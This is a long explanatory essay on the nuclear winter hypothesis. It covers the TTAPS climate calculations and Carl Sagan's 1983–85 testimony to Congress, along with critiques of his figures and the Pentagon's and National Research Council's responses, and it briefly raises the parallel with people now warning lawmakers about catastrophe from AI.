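# Nuclear winter before Congress: what Carl Sagan and his critics told lawmakers, how the science was revised, and what the episode means for witnesses on AI

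## How smoke from a nuclear war could cool the planet

Nuclear winter is a hypothetical period of severe cold and darkness, lasting months or years, that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. The atmospheric scientist Richard Turco coined the phrase, according to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*, for a study he published in December 1983 with Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan. The study became known as TTAPS, from the initials of their surnames. Sagan, a Cornell University astronomer whom millions of Americans knew from television, presented its findings to the public and to the US Congress. Climate modellers soon lowered the estimates of cooling. Since 2007 several groups have again found severe and lasting effects, but laboratories still disagree. People who now warn legislators of a catastrophe from AI must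 also describe a disaster that nobody has observed.

*Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983) put the American and Soviet arsenals at close to 50,000 weapons, with a combined yield of about 15,000 megatons (one megaton is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT). Relations between the two countries were very bad that year. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and in November Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe.

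### From the explosion to the smoke

A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that can ignite a large area at once. The effect on the climate depends on the target. A warhead that bursts at ground level to destroy a missile silo throws up mainly dust, while one that bursts in the air above a city starts fires. Military planners distinguish counterforce attacks, on military targets such as silos, from countervalue attacks, on cities and industry, but Sagan pointed out that many military targets lie in or near cities. The atmospheric weapons tests, which came to hundreds of megatons, produced no cooling that anyone detected, because the testing countries spread the explosions over many years and set them off above deserts, coral atolls and tundra, where there was little to burn.

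*Nuclear winter*, a 1985 review for physicists by Levi and Rothman, gives the mass of smoke from a war as the product of four numbers: the area burned, the fuel that burns on each unit of that area, the share of that fuel that turns into smoke, and the share of the smoke that is not washed out by "black rain" from the fire's own cloud. For the outer parts of cities, TTAPS assumed 228,000 square kilometres, 1.5 grams of fuel per square centimetre, 4.5 percent and 75 percent, which gives 115 million tonnes of smoke, or 115 teragrams (Tg). City centres and forests brought the total to 210 Tg. None of the four numbers was well known, and when Levi and Rothman combined the plausible ranges, they got results from 4 to 318 Tg.

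The effect of smoke depends on what burns as well as how much. Soot, or black carbon, is the dark part of smoke. According to Levi and Rothman, elemental carbon makes up about 10 percent of the smoke from burning vegetation and up to about 80 percent of the smoke from oil and gas fires. Soot strongly absorbs visible sunlight but lets most infrared radiation through. A layer of it therefore blocks sunlight while letting heat from the ground escape to space, which is the reverse of the greenhouse effect. Dust mostly scatters light, and much of the scattered light still reaches the ground.

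### Why the height of the smoke matters

Most smoke from ordinary fires stays in the troposphere, the layer of air where weather occurs. Particles there last about a week, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), because cloud droplets form on them or raindrops sweep them up, and the rain brings them down.

The stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere, is too dry for rain to wash particles out. Its air also grows warmer with height, which keeps it from overturning. Gravity still pulls particles down, but very slowly when they are this small. In calm air at ground-level pressure, a particle a tenth of a micrometre across falls about 8 centimetres in a day, and one ten times wider falls about 3 metres. Particles from volcanic eruptions stay in the stratosphere for one to several years.

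Smoke can get that high in two stages. In the first, the heat of the fire lifts it. Plumes over burning cities typically rise 1 to 7 kilometres, but a firestorm, a mass fire with one strong central updraft that draws wind in from all sides, can push smoke much higher. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* (Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, 1986) puts the plume over Hamburg in 1943 at 9 to 12 kilometres. It also describes a computer simulation of a burning Denver, in which a very intense fire sent more than half of its smoke above the top of the troposphere, at about 10 kilometres. A fire with a tenth of the heat left much more of its smoke near the ground. Levi and Rothman count firestorms in only about 5 percent of fire-bomb raids in the Second World War.

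Soot absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which makes the smoke rise. Researchers observed this after the Australian wildfires of 2019–20, when smoke rose from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March. Soot that initially gets only as high as the upper troposphere can therefore reach the stratosphere, although how much soot from a city would get that far is now the most disputed step in the process.

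Once in the stratosphere, soot outlasts volcanic particles because it keeps rising against the pull of gravity. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), Robock, Oman and colleagues ran a simulation in which the mass of soot took six years to fall to about 37 percent of its starting value, against one year for particles from a typical eruption. The National Academies compare other models of the same case, which give times from two or three years to about eight. TTAPS expected winds to carry the smoke around the Earth within one or two weeks. In newer models, the stratospheric soot takes some months to spread evenly around the Northern Hemisphere and builds up later in the Southern.

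### How much sunlight a given mass of soot removes

Physicists measure the darkness of a smoke layer by its optical depth. To find it, take the mass of soot above each square metre of ground and multiply by the absorption coefficient, which is the area of light that one gram of soot blocks:

optical depth = absorption coefficient × mass of soot ÷ area covered

The share of a direct overhead beam of sunlight that gets through is e^(−optical depth), so each added unit of optical depth cuts the beam by a factor of about 2.7. For pure soot, Robock and colleagues used a coefficient of 6.21 square metres per gram. Smoke as a whole absorbs less per gram. Levi and Rothman give a coefficient of 2 to 5, and TTAPS used 2.

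Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) say in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* that the present American and Russian arsenals could still produce 150 Tg of soot, or 1.5 × 10^14 grams. Spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere's 2.55 × 10^14 square metres, that is 0.59 grams per square metre. Multiplying by 6.21 square metres per gram gives an optical depth of about 3.65, at which e^(−3.65), or about 2.6 percent, of direct sunlight would get through the soot. For a regional war, the 2007 simulation assumed that two subtropical countries each dropped 50 Hiroshima-size bombs on the other's cities, sending up to 5 Tg of soot into the upper troposphere.

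| Soot | Spread evenly over | Grams per square metre | Optical depth | Direct sunlight lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 Tg | Northern Hemisphere | 0.59 | 3.65 | 97% |
| 150 Tg | Whole globe | 0.29 | 1.83 | 84% |
| 5 Tg | Northern Hemisphere | 0.020 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 5 Tg | Whole globe | 0.010 | 0.06 | 6% |

This estimate is rough because it ignores scattering and assumes the sun is directly overhead. When the sun is 60 degrees from the vertical, its light passes through twice as much smoke, and 5 Tg spread over the globe removes 11 percent of the beam instead of 6. The estimate roughly agrees with the full climate model of Robock and colleagues, which gave a peak loss of 15 watts per square metre for the 5 Tg war, a little under a tenth of the sunlight that the ground normally absorbs.

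The National Academies found that surface sunlight falls by about 2.7 watts per square metre for each teragram of soot up to about 5 Tg, and that additional soot then has less effect because less light is left to block. With 75 Tg over the hemisphere instead of 150, the loss would drop only from the table's 97 percent to 84 percent, whereas halving 5 Tg would halve the loss. An error in the soot estimate therefore affects the estimated loss of daylight more for a small war than for a large one.

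### From darkness to failed harvests

When smoke blocks sunlight, land cools within days, but the sea cools slowly because water holds so much heat. Sagan expected ocean temperatures to fall by a few degrees at most and the effects to be milder on coasts than deep inside continents.

The cooling also depends on the height of the smoke. Levi and Rothman use a toy planet with one layer of greenhouse gases and a surface at 30 °C. A layer of perfectly black smoke above the gases cools the surface to −39 °C. The same smoke below the gases cools it only to 9 °C, because the gases trap the heat that the smoke gives off. Thin smoke at low altitude might warm the ground slightly.

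Cooling can ruin crops without freezing the ground solid. After the Tambora volcano erupted in Indonesia in 1815, average temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere fell by perhaps less than a degree, yet frosts struck New England in every month of the following summer. Sagan, drawing on two colleagues' private advice, wrote that a drop of 12 to 15 °C would by itself end wheat and corn production in the United States. Robock and colleagues simulated a regional war and found a global average cooling of 1.25 °C, about 10 percent less rain and snow, and a shorter frost-free season for several years. Birks and Stephens (1986) explain in *Possible Toxic Environments Following a Nuclear War* that a summer war would do the most harm, because plants are growing then and there is more sunlight to lose. Hunger would also reach countries that were not bombed, and Sagan gave the example of Japan, which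 imported 75 percent of its food.

### Crutzen, Birks and the TTAPS calculation

Paul Crutzen and John Birks came to the question of smoke almost by accident. *Ambio*, a Swedish environmental journal, planned a special issue on nuclear war for 1982, as the peace movement was growing again, and asked Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist, to write about the atmosphere. Martin's *Nuclear winter* (1988) recounts that he and Birks, his collaborator, first looked at the ozone layer. They found no large loss, because both superpowers had replaced many of their biggest bombs with smaller warheads whose clouds do not rise as high. They also wondered whether pollution from so many fires would cause worldwide smog. Such smog needs sunlight, Birks and Stephens explain, and the worry that smoke would block it led Crutzen and Birks to make the first estimate of the amount of smoke.

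Crutzen and Birks assumed that a million square kilometres of forest would burn. They concluded that sunlight at noon would fall by at least a factor of two, and possibly by more than a hundred, as quoted on the site AZ Quotes. Robock and colleagues note that Crutzen and Birks did not say whether the darkness would warm or cool the surface.

The TTAPS group took up that question. Two of its members, Pollack and Toon of NASA, had already calculated how much volcanic dust should cool the Earth. Sagan (1983) reported in *Nuclear Winter* that their results, generally a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. This was a fair test of the method for thin dust, but a much weaker one for thick black smoke, which nobody had measured on the scale expected from a nuclear war.

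Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), in *Nuclear winter*, linked three calculations. They first estimated how much smoke and dust would rise, and how high, from a war scenario that set the number, yield and targets of the explosions. They then used a model of particle behaviour to track how the clouds changed over time. Finally, a model of a single column of air calculated the temperature at each height from the effects of sunlight, infrared radiation and rising warm air. In the baseline war, which used 5,000 megatons in about 10,400 explosions, with a fifth of the yield falling on cities and industry, the land cooled by roughly 30 °C within 20 days. In runs with dust alone, it cooled by only about 3 °C on average over the first year. Smoke caused the deep cold, and dust, much of which the fireballs carried straight into the stratosphere, made it last.

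The single-column model was a severe simplification. It represented a planet made entirely of land, with smoke spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere from the start and no horizontal winds to bring in warm sea air. It also had no seasons, Martin points out, because it used sunlight averaged over the year. The group estimated that oceans would reduce the cooling by about 30 percent in the middle of continents and 70 percent near coasts. Sagan also conceded that winds might moderate the cold by some 30 percent, but he left the correction out of his discussion "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out some effects that could worsen the cold, such as the dryness of the upper troposphere, which might keep smoke aloft for longer than the model allowed. Only three-dimensional models could determine how these errors balanced, and the first of them were just appearing.

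Much of the later argument depended on one scenario, in which 1,000 explosions totalling only 100 megatons, all on city centres, cooled the land about as sharply as the baseline war with fifty times the yield. The abstract of *Nuclear winter* therefore put the threshold for major climatic effects at perhaps 100 megatons, though it described the results in general as "necessarily imprecise". Levi and Rothman traced the cooling to the model's inputs. For this scenario TTAPS had raised the assumed fuel, the share of each city that counts as centre and the smoke per unit of fuel, so the fires gave nearly ten times as much smoke as they would have with the baseline values. Sagan described the scenario as the burning centres of 100 major cities, but Levi and Rothman estimated that the burned area equalled a tenth of the built-up land of about 1,000 cities, home to more than 500 million people.

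## The case Sagan put to Congress, 1983 to 1985

Members of Congress heard scientists on the environmental effects of nuclear war at least six times between 1982 and 1985:

- 15 September 1982: The House Committee on Science and Technology, in *The consequences of nuclear war on the global environment* (1983), printed a hearing of its Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight. A United Nations bibliography lists a contribution by J. S. Chang and D. J. Wuebbles, who modelled the atmosphere. TTAPS was still more than a year away.
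- 8 December 1983: Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield hosted a forum of American and Soviet scientists. The speakers, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *U.S.–Soviet Forum on Nuclear Winter* (1984), included Sagan, the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, the Soviet physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Sergei Kapitsa, and the Soviet climate modeller Vladimir Alexandrov.
- 11 and 12 July 1984: The Joint Economic Committee, which draws its members from both houses, heard Sagan on both days.
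- 12 September 1984: The Subcommittee on Natural Resources, Agriculture Research and Environment heard Sagan, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, the physicist Edward Teller and several Soviet climate experts. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Climatic, biological, and strategic effects of nuclear war* (1984) is the record.
- 14 March 1985: The same subcommittee sat jointly with the House Interior Committee's Subcommittee on Energy and the Environment. The witnesses included Sagan and Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense.
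- 2 and 3 October 1985: The Senate Armed Services Committee, in *Nuclear winter and its implications* (1986), printed two days of hearings.

Before he testified to the Joint Economic Committee, Sagan had published his whole argument, including its claims about temperatures and treaties, in *Foreign Affairs*, a journal for diplomats and strategists. The article gives the reasoning behind much of what he told the committee.

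### The rule Sagan set himself

Sagan opened the article by arguing that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims with lower stakes. He wrote that the long-term consequences of nuclear war could not be tested by experiment without fighting one. He also expected people to resist his finding for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Most people avoid thinking about such a frightening subject, and officials might take the finding as a rebuke for the arms race they had helped to run.

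To meet the rule, he pointed out that almost 100 scientists had examined the work at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. Other groups had made half a dozen calculations that agreed with it, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences had reached similar conclusions. He thanked readers of an earlier draft, who ranged from George Kennan, the diplomat who wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons, to Teller, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb. He added that none of them was responsible for his conclusions.

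Outside readers could not yet see much of this support, because the TTAPS paper, a companion paper by biologists and the Academy's report were all in press when Sagan wrote. He and Ehrlich had announced the findings at a two-day conference in Washington starting on 31 October 1983, some weeks before *Science* printed the TTAPS paper. Time reported in *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* that about 600 scientists and environmentalists attended, and that four Soviet scientists spoke by satellite from Moscow. It also quoted Randall Kehler, the coordinator of the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, who thought that nobody could now dismiss such warnings as activists' rhetoric.

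The Soviet calculation was the most politically important support for Sagan's case, and he thanked his Soviet colleagues for "independent confirmations". It was independent in that Alexandrov and his co-author G. L. Stenchikov used a three-dimensional model, with the winds and geography that the TTAPS model lacked. But Frank von Hippel, the physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, noted that they had taken the amount of sunlight blocked, and for how long, from the 1982 paper by Crutzen and Birks that had also inspired TTAPS. Their result could therefore support the claim that so much darkness would bring severe cold, but not the claim that a war would produce so much darkness, which depended on the mass of smoke, the least certain quantity in the calculation.

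### Three wars and their temperatures

Sagan gave the Joint Economic Committee results for wars of very different sizes. The temperatures below are the ones he gave the committee, and the yields and numbers of explosions come from the table in his article.

| War | Total yield | Explosions | Share of yield on cities and industry | Result for land in the Northern Hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
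| Baseline: silos, other military targets, cities and industry | 5,000 megatons | 10,400 | 20% | Interiors cool by over 30 °C |
| Missile silos only | 3,000 megatons | 2,250 | 0% | Cooling of 6 to 8 °C |
| Centres of 100 cities only | 100 megatons | 1,000 | 100% | Temperature falls below −20 °C |

The figure for the city attack is a temperature, and the other two are temperature drops. In the article, Sagan compared every war with the Northern Hemisphere's average temperature across all latitudes and seasons. A northern country in winter would therefore start colder than his chart showed, and a tropical one warmer.

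Sagan compared these numbers with past climates. Over the last thousand years the average temperature of the hemisphere had varied by only about 1 °C, and a cooling of that size would nearly end wheat growing in Canada. A typical ice age was about 10 °C colder. An ice age lasts for thousands of years, whereas the cold after a war would arrive within weeks and lift in months to a few years. He did not expect nuclear winter to set off a new ice age.

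The scenario of a war against silos considered only the effects of dust. Sagan assumed that "not a blade of grass" would burn, and that each megaton would lift 25,000 tons of fine dust into the upper atmosphere. He thought it highly conservative to assume no fires, because many silos stand among farmland and brush, and other military targets lie near forests or towns. The city war would produce almost no dust but a great deal of smoke. It involved a thousand 100-kiloton warheads, each with about eight times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and ten would fall on each city.

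The city result startled people most. Levi and Rothman traced it to raised inputs, one of which appears in the notes to Sagan's table. The share of material burned in city centres that rose as smoke was 1.1 percent in the baseline war and 3.3 percent in the city war. Sagan still labelled the city war "nominal", his word for cases that used the most probable values, and did not explain in the article why the most probable value differed between the two wars.

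The article also described wars worse than the baseline, including one of 10,000 megatons in 16,160 explosions, with less favourable but still plausible assumptions about dust. In that war, average daylight across the hemisphere fell to about 0.1 percent of normal, too little for any photosynthesis. In the baseline and city wars it fell to a few percent, near the level at which many plants make barely as much food as they use. In the northern zone where most of the bombs would fall, it might be too dark to see at midday for more than a week.

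### Conservative figures, slow recovery and no refuge

Sagan told the committee that his figures were conservative, meaning the truth could well be worse. The article gives other reasons besides the dryness of the upper troposphere. Smoke would warm the air above while the ground cooled, which would make the lower atmosphere as still as the stratosphere and keep particles up longer. If an early strike destroyed headquarters and communications, local commanders could also go on launching missiles for weeks, and the new fires would add more smoke.

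Sagan's claim that his estimates were conservative holds best for the silo war, in which he left out every fire. It is harder to defend for the baseline, because there he also left out the moderating effect of winds. A planner might reasonably ignore that effect and prepare for the worse case. But an estimate that omits both warming and cooling corrections is not conservative in the sense of probably understating the cold.

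He told the committee that recovery might take a decade, longer than any estimate in the article. In the article, temperatures recovered in months to a few years, and full daylight took a year or more to return after the larger wars.

Sagan also thought people in the Southern Hemisphere would not escape. Sunlight would heat the dust and soot over the northern targets so strongly that it would change the circulation of the whole atmosphere, and winds would carry fine particles across the equator within weeks. Some studies also assumed that more than 100 megatons would fall on targets in the tropics and the south. Sagan expected the south to be less cold and dark than the north, but he thought smaller changes could do great harm in the tropics. Temperatures there vary little through the year, so plants and animals have little tolerance for cold, and two-thirds of all species live within 25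 degrees of the equator. In the Soviet model, which Sagan called very crude, some of the worst cold was in places no one expected to be bombed. Forty days after the war, temperatures in the model were 15 to more than 40 °C lower in a region stretching from Chad to Novosibirsk and from the Caspian Sea to Sri Lanka.

### From failed harvests to extinction

Sagan argued that the cold could lead to human extinction through shortages of food and water, disease, and the loss of wild plants and animals. Three-quarters of Americans lived in or near cities, and a city held about a week's supply of food. Stored grain might feed the survivors for more than a year, but Sagan expected most of it never to reach them, because transport and civil order would have collapsed. The ground would freeze to a depth of about a metre and fresh water would turn to ice. Few people would have fuel to melt it, and fallout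 would contaminate the snow.

Radiation would weaken the survivors further. With excellent medical care, a dose of about 450 rads kills half of healthy adults; Sagan thought 350 rads or less would be enough after a war. In a 10,000-megaton war, outdoor doses in the fallout plumes would exceed the lethal level over more than 30 percent of northern mid-latitude land. Once the smoke from a very large war cleared, ultraviolet light at the ground could reach three to five times its normal level because the explosions would have damaged the ozone layer. Radiation and ultraviolet light both suppress the immune system. Birds are more sensitive to radiation than the insects they eat, so insects that carry disease might multiply.

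People would turn to wild food just as it was failing too. In the sea, darkness would kill the floating plants that feed small animals, which feed fish. Sagan worried most about what he called synergisms, combinations of harms that do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. He conceded that scientists had no experimental knowledge of cold, darkness, poisons and radiation acting at once, even in an aquarium.

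Sagan based his claim about extinction on the companion paper, whose lead author was Ehrlich. Forty biologists had met in April 1983 to consider what the climate TTAPS predicted would do to living things. They expected most tropical plants and animals to die out, along with most land vertebrates of the northern temperate zone. Taking into account perhaps two billion direct deaths as well, they wrote that there might eventually be no human survivors in the Northern Hemisphere. They thought almost any realistic war between the superpowers could cause an extinction at least as severe as the one that ended the dinosaurs, in which case the extinction of *Homo sapiens* "cannot be excluded". In September 1984 witnesses again compared nuclear war with the end of the dinosaurs, and the panel included Gould, who studied extinctions.

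Sagan quoted the biologists as a separate group that had assessed the TTAPS results, but he was one of their paper's twenty authors, as the article's notes disclose. The biologists also took the TTAPS climate projections as given, so their judgement added expertise about ecosystems but could be no more certain than the projected cold and darkness.

In July 1984 Sagan used the biologists' cautious wording and told the committee that human extinction could not be excluded. He had gone further in the closing summary of his *Foreign Affairs* article, writing of "a real danger" of extinction. He attached no probability to either claim.

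Sagan put a number on the loss from extinction. He assumed that the population would stay at about five billion, that people would live about 100 years, and that humanity would last some ten million years, a typical span for a successful species. That is 100,000 lifetimes, so extinction would prevent the births of some 500 trillion people. He concluded that extinction was about a million times worse than a war that killed "only" hundreds of millions. By the same arithmetic, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 500 million people. Sagan did not extend the calculation this way, but it explains why the mere possibility of extinction mattered so much to him.

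### What he conceded

The article contains more caveats than its conclusions suggest. Sagan wrote that no one knew how many warheads a war would use, and that his calculations "are not, and cannot be, assured prognostications" of its consequences. He thought an accurate three-dimensional calculation would help, and he did not know how dangerous the poisonous smog from burning plastics would be. "We do not and cannot know that the worst would happen," he wrote. He allowed that an undiscovered effect might prevent it, but added that overlooked effects had nearly always turned out to make matters worse.

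He was much firmer elsewhere in the same article. He wrote that TTAPS "demonstrates" that severe and prolonged cold would follow a nuclear war, and that there seemed to be no significant disagreement about the conclusions. He could hold both views because he thought the exact figures were uncertain but the general result was established.

Besides his rule about evidence, Sagan argued that people facing so serious a danger should think through the worst outcome, particularly if it has more than a tiny chance of happening. Together, these principles mean high stakes raise the standard of proof for someone who announces a catastrophe and lower the amount of proof a government should wait for before it acts, so evidence strong enough to justify a precaution may still be too weak to support the word "demonstrates".

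### The threshold

Much of the policy argument rested on the threshold, the number of weapons above which a war could bring on nuclear winter. Sagan told the Joint Economic Committee that it lay between a few hundred and a few thousand weapons. The article put the threshold at a few hundred explosions over cities for fires, and at 2,000 to 3,000 powerful explosions at ground level, for example on silos, for dust. For the existing arsenals, with their mixture of weapons and targets, he estimated "very roughly" 500 to 2,000 warheads.

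These counts were based on about 100 million tonnes of smoke in the troposphere, or of fine dust in the stratosphere, released at about the same time. Spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, that much smoke comes to 0.39 grams per square metre. With the TTAPS absorption coefficient of 2 square metres per gram, its optical depth is 0.78, so it absorbs about 54 percent of the light from an overhead sun and about 79 percent when the sun is 60 degrees from the vertical.

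Sagan believed that effects stayed minor up to the threshold and then grew quickly. The loss of sunlight shows no such threshold, because it levels off as more soot is added. A threshold could still exist in later effects, such as when a growing season becomes too short for a crop, but it would then depend on the crop and the place.

Sagan counted warheads rather than megatons because even small weapons can set cities on fire. By that count, he wrote, the United States had crossed the threshold around 1953 and the Soviet Union around 1966. When he wrote, the two countries together held about 18,000 strategic warheads, meaning those designed to reach the other's homeland. He thought the wide range of estimates for the threshold was a reason for caution, and that a prudent government would assume a threshold below the lowest estimate.

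### Why a first strike would punish the attacker

The first premise of Sagan's policy argument was that a surprise attack on the other side's missiles would alter the climate enough to harm the attacker's own country, even if the victim did not retaliate. In ordinary deterrence, the threat of retaliation holds an attacker back. Strategists in 1983 worried that accurate missiles with several warheads each might destroy so much of the enemy's force that a leader would be tempted to strike first.

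Sagan counted about 1,050 land-based strategic missiles in the United States and about 1,400 in the Soviet Union, plus dozens of bomber bases, command centres and submarine ports on each side. An attacker would need two or three warheads to be fairly sure of destroying each target, so a convincing first strike would take between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads, which is close to the threshold for silo attacks or well above it. Even without retaliation, the attacker would enjoy "a pyrrhic victory of ten days' duration" before winds carried the cold to its own territory. The case was even stronger if the victim retaliated, since a tenth of a 5,000-warhead arsenal, or 500 warheads, would be enough in Sagan's view to cause the catastrophe if they fell on cities.

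The weak point is the claim that an attack without retaliation amounts to suicide. Sagan's silo war, with 2,250 explosions, cooled the land by 6 to 8 °C, about half the 12 to 15 °C that he thought would be enough to end American wheat and corn production. At 25,000 tons per megaton, its 3,000 megatons would lift no more than 75 million tons of fine dust, below his threshold of about 100 million. For the attack to be suicidal, he needed fires around the silos and bases, or radiation and social breakdown on top of the cold, or more dust. He expected all of these to some degree, and a harsher case in his table, with 5,000 megatons and six times as much dust per megaton, gives 750 million tons. The claim therefore depended on effects of fire and dust that the silo calculation had left out or that no one had measured at that scale.

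Sagan argued that deterrence also depended on what leaders believed. Borrowing a term from the strategist Herman Kahn, he called the arsenals a Doomsday Machine, a device that destroys everyone once a war sets it off, and remarked that such a machine can't deter anyone who hasn't heard of it. The better leaders understood nuclear winter, he wrote, the less likely a first strike would be. On this view, a public warning would itself help reduce the danger.

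Sagan considered whether an attacker might stay just under the threshold for nuclear winter and count on the victim not to push the world over it. He thought this was a bad gamble because an attack that small would leave most of the victim's weapons intact. The victim might retaliate against a few cities at once, or months later when the smoke had thinned.

### Why shelters and neutrality would fail

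Sagan's next premise was that civil defence could not protect people. The usual shelter plans provided food and water for a week or two. Surviving a nuclear winter would require months of heat, filtered air and supplies, which most families, even in rich countries, could not afford. People who came out after six or nine months would find strong ultraviolet light, spreading insects and no working farms. Even perfect shelters for every American and Soviet citizen would not protect people in other countries.

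Before TTAPS, governments in Africa or Latin America could expect a nuclear war in the north to wreck their trade but not their countries. Sagan now thought that countries outside the conflict, such as India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, could collapse even if no bombs fell on them. Countries that imported much of their food, or where many people were already hungry, were in most danger. He allowed that Argentina, Australia and South Africa might keep farming if the effects in the south proved small. Since neutral governments now had their own survival at stake, he hoped they would put diplomatic and economic pressure on the nuclear powers, which he expected to matter "at least marginally".

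### The remedies he turned down

Before turning to disarmament, Sagan considered ways to keep large arsenals and still avoid nuclear winter. He rejected missile defence, which President Reagan had proposed in March 1983, because too many warheads would get through. Optimists put the share at 5 to 30 percent. In an attack with 18,000 warheads, that would be 900 to 5,400, enough to reach or pass the threshold for nuclear winter. Sagan thought the more competent estimates were 50 to 99 percent. Some defences would also intercept warheads at low altitude, where the explosions could start fires.

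A treaty to spare cities might avoid the worst smoke, but inspectors could not verify it, because a technician could change a missile's target coordinates an hour after they left. A ban on warheads above 300 or 400 kilotons would protect the ozone layer but would do nothing about smoke from cities.

The most serious alternative was to change the weapons themselves. A one-kiloton warhead that burrowed two or three metres before exploding would dig a crater about 60 metres wide, enough to destroy a hardened silo if the missile was accurate to a few dozen metres. It would start few fires and raise little dust. Sagan accepted that several thousand such explosions at once might not cause a nuclear winter, but he objected that the warheads would be "the perfect post-TTAPS first-strike weapon", because they would remove the penalty that made a first strike irrational. The change would also take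 years, during which both sides would have enough new weapons to alarm each other and enough old ones to cause a nuclear winter.

### Cutting the arsenals by a factor of ten

Sagan told the Joint Economic Committee that the nuclear arsenals should shrink by a factor of ten or more. In *Foreign Affairs* he called for a cut of more than 90 percent, somewhat deeper than the 84 percent Kennan had proposed in 1981. He thought deterrence would survive the reduction. Governments in the 1950s and 1960s had publicly described arsenals on the order of a thousand warheads as enough to destroy either superpower.

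The target followed only loosely from the threshold. A 90 percent cut from 18,000 strategic warheads would leave 1,800, still within his range of 500 to 2,000. Reaching 500 would take a cut of about 97 percent, and the margin he recommended to a prudent government would require more. The uncertainty in the threshold therefore affected the size of the cut much more than the case for making one.

He compared the proposals before Congress by how soon each would bring the arsenals below the threshold. Supporters of the freeze on new weapons sponsored by Kennedy and Hatfield often spoke of following it with annual reductions of 5 to 10 percent. Cutting 18,000 warheads to 2,000 would take about 43 years at 5 percent and about 21 years at 10 percent. Representative Albert Gore's version of "build-down", which allowed new missiles in exchange for retiring more old warheads, would not reach the threshold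 until about 2020, which Sagan found too slow. Kennan's "deep cuts" would reach it by about 2000, after halving the arsenals around 1995.

Sagan acknowledged that reducing the arsenals would create a new danger. As they shrank, one side might become able to destroy nearly all the other's silos without crossing the threshold for nuclear winter, and the risk of nuclear winter would no longer deter the attack. He wanted both sides to keep forces that a first strike could not reach, such as submarines, until late in the process, and to replace multiple-warhead missiles with single-warhead ones.

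### Before the lawmakers

Speakers at the Senate forum of December 1983 presented the findings together with arms-control proposals. The sponsors of the freeze resolution hosted the forum. Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, endorsed the freeze as a first step, and Kapitsa said that the choice was "one freeze or another". Ehrlich objected that a reduction to 5,000 weapons was not enough because it was "far above threshold", though he admitted that nobody knew exactly where the threshold was. The Federation of American Scientists reported that Kennedy summed up in Sagan's language, calling the arsenals a doomsday machine that the country now had to dismantle.

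Teller, a leading defender of the American weapons programme, testified on the same panel as Sagan at the House hearing of September 1984. According to the summary published with the record, the witnesses agreed that scientists understood a single explosion well but the overlapping effects of many explosions poorly. They also described international research that might narrow the uncertainties.

By March 1985 the Defense Department had replied in a study sent to Congress. The department accepted that nuclear war could bring on a deep freeze that ended civilisation, but saw no need to re-examine strategy. Sagan told the two House subcommittees that the Pentagon had used the subject to justify its existing policies when it should have reconsidered them. He said the paper would have earned a student in his graduate seminar a "D", or a "C minus" if he was in a good mood, according to the Los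 Angeles Times article *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*.

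## The case for leaving policy unchanged: the Reagan administration and other sceptics

On 12 July 1984, the second day of the Joint Economic Committee's hearings, Richard Wagner, who advised the secretary of defense on nuclear weapons, gave the administration's answer to Sagan. He told the committee that results so far ranged from a nuclear winter to very little effect, and he doubted that anyone would soon learn which was right. Modellers tune climate models to reproduce measured weather, but nobody has measured an atmosphere full of smoke from burning cities, so a model that handles today's climate well could be badly wrong about the climate after a war. Wagner argued that the best protection against nuclear winter was still to prevent nuclear war by deterrence.

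This answer holds however the science turns out. The country would need deterrence as much as before if the smoke proved harmless, and more if it proved deadly, so no finding about the climate could count against the policy.

Senator William Proxmire, a member of the committee, said he had struggled to find an independent scientist who would go further than Wagner and testify against the theory. That is weak evidence that scientists agreed, because the subject was so new that some of the underlying work had not yet been peer reviewed, and few people outside the groups that had made the calculations could challenge them.

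### The National Research Council's "clear possibility"

Sagan had cited a National Academy of Sciences panel in support of his case before its report was public. The National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, released that report, *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange*, on 11 December 1984. The Defense Department had requested and paid for the study. George Carrier of Harvard chaired the committee of 18, which included two retired vice admirals. It also included Birks, Toon and Turco, whose own work it was judging.

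A week later Knox, a scientist at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, sent the summary to colleagues, including Teller. In *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study* (Knox, 1984), he told them that the report could have been better but that he was relieved it was as good as it was. He thought the committee had played down the uncertainty about smoke from forest and city fires, which might be larger than the uncertainty about how fast smoke particles clump together and wash out.

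The committee assumed a war of 6,500 megatons, about half of the world's arsenals. About 1,500 megatons would explode at ground level, and another 1,500 would hit military, economic and political targets that happened to be in or near about 1,000 of the largest cities. The committee also assumed that half of the smoke from city fires would wash out of the plumes at once, although it had little evidence of removal on that scale. Half of the remaining smoke in the lowest 5 kilometres would be gone in three days, and half of the smoke above that in 30 days.

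Even so, sunlight under the average layer of smoke would fall by a factor of 100. Climate models suggested that a summer war could cool the continents of the northern temperate zone by 10 to 25 °C. A winter war might change temperatures there very little but cool the regions farther south. The committee could not endorse any specific temperature with confidence, and offered its estimates only as a general indication of how serious the effects might be.

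The committee's main conclusion, which Weinberger later reprinted for Congress, was that there was "a clear possibility" of severe effects over great portions of the northern temperate zone. The committee said this conclusion would not hold if one or more of the effects lay near the mild end of its range, or if everyone had overlooked something that would make the outcome less severe.

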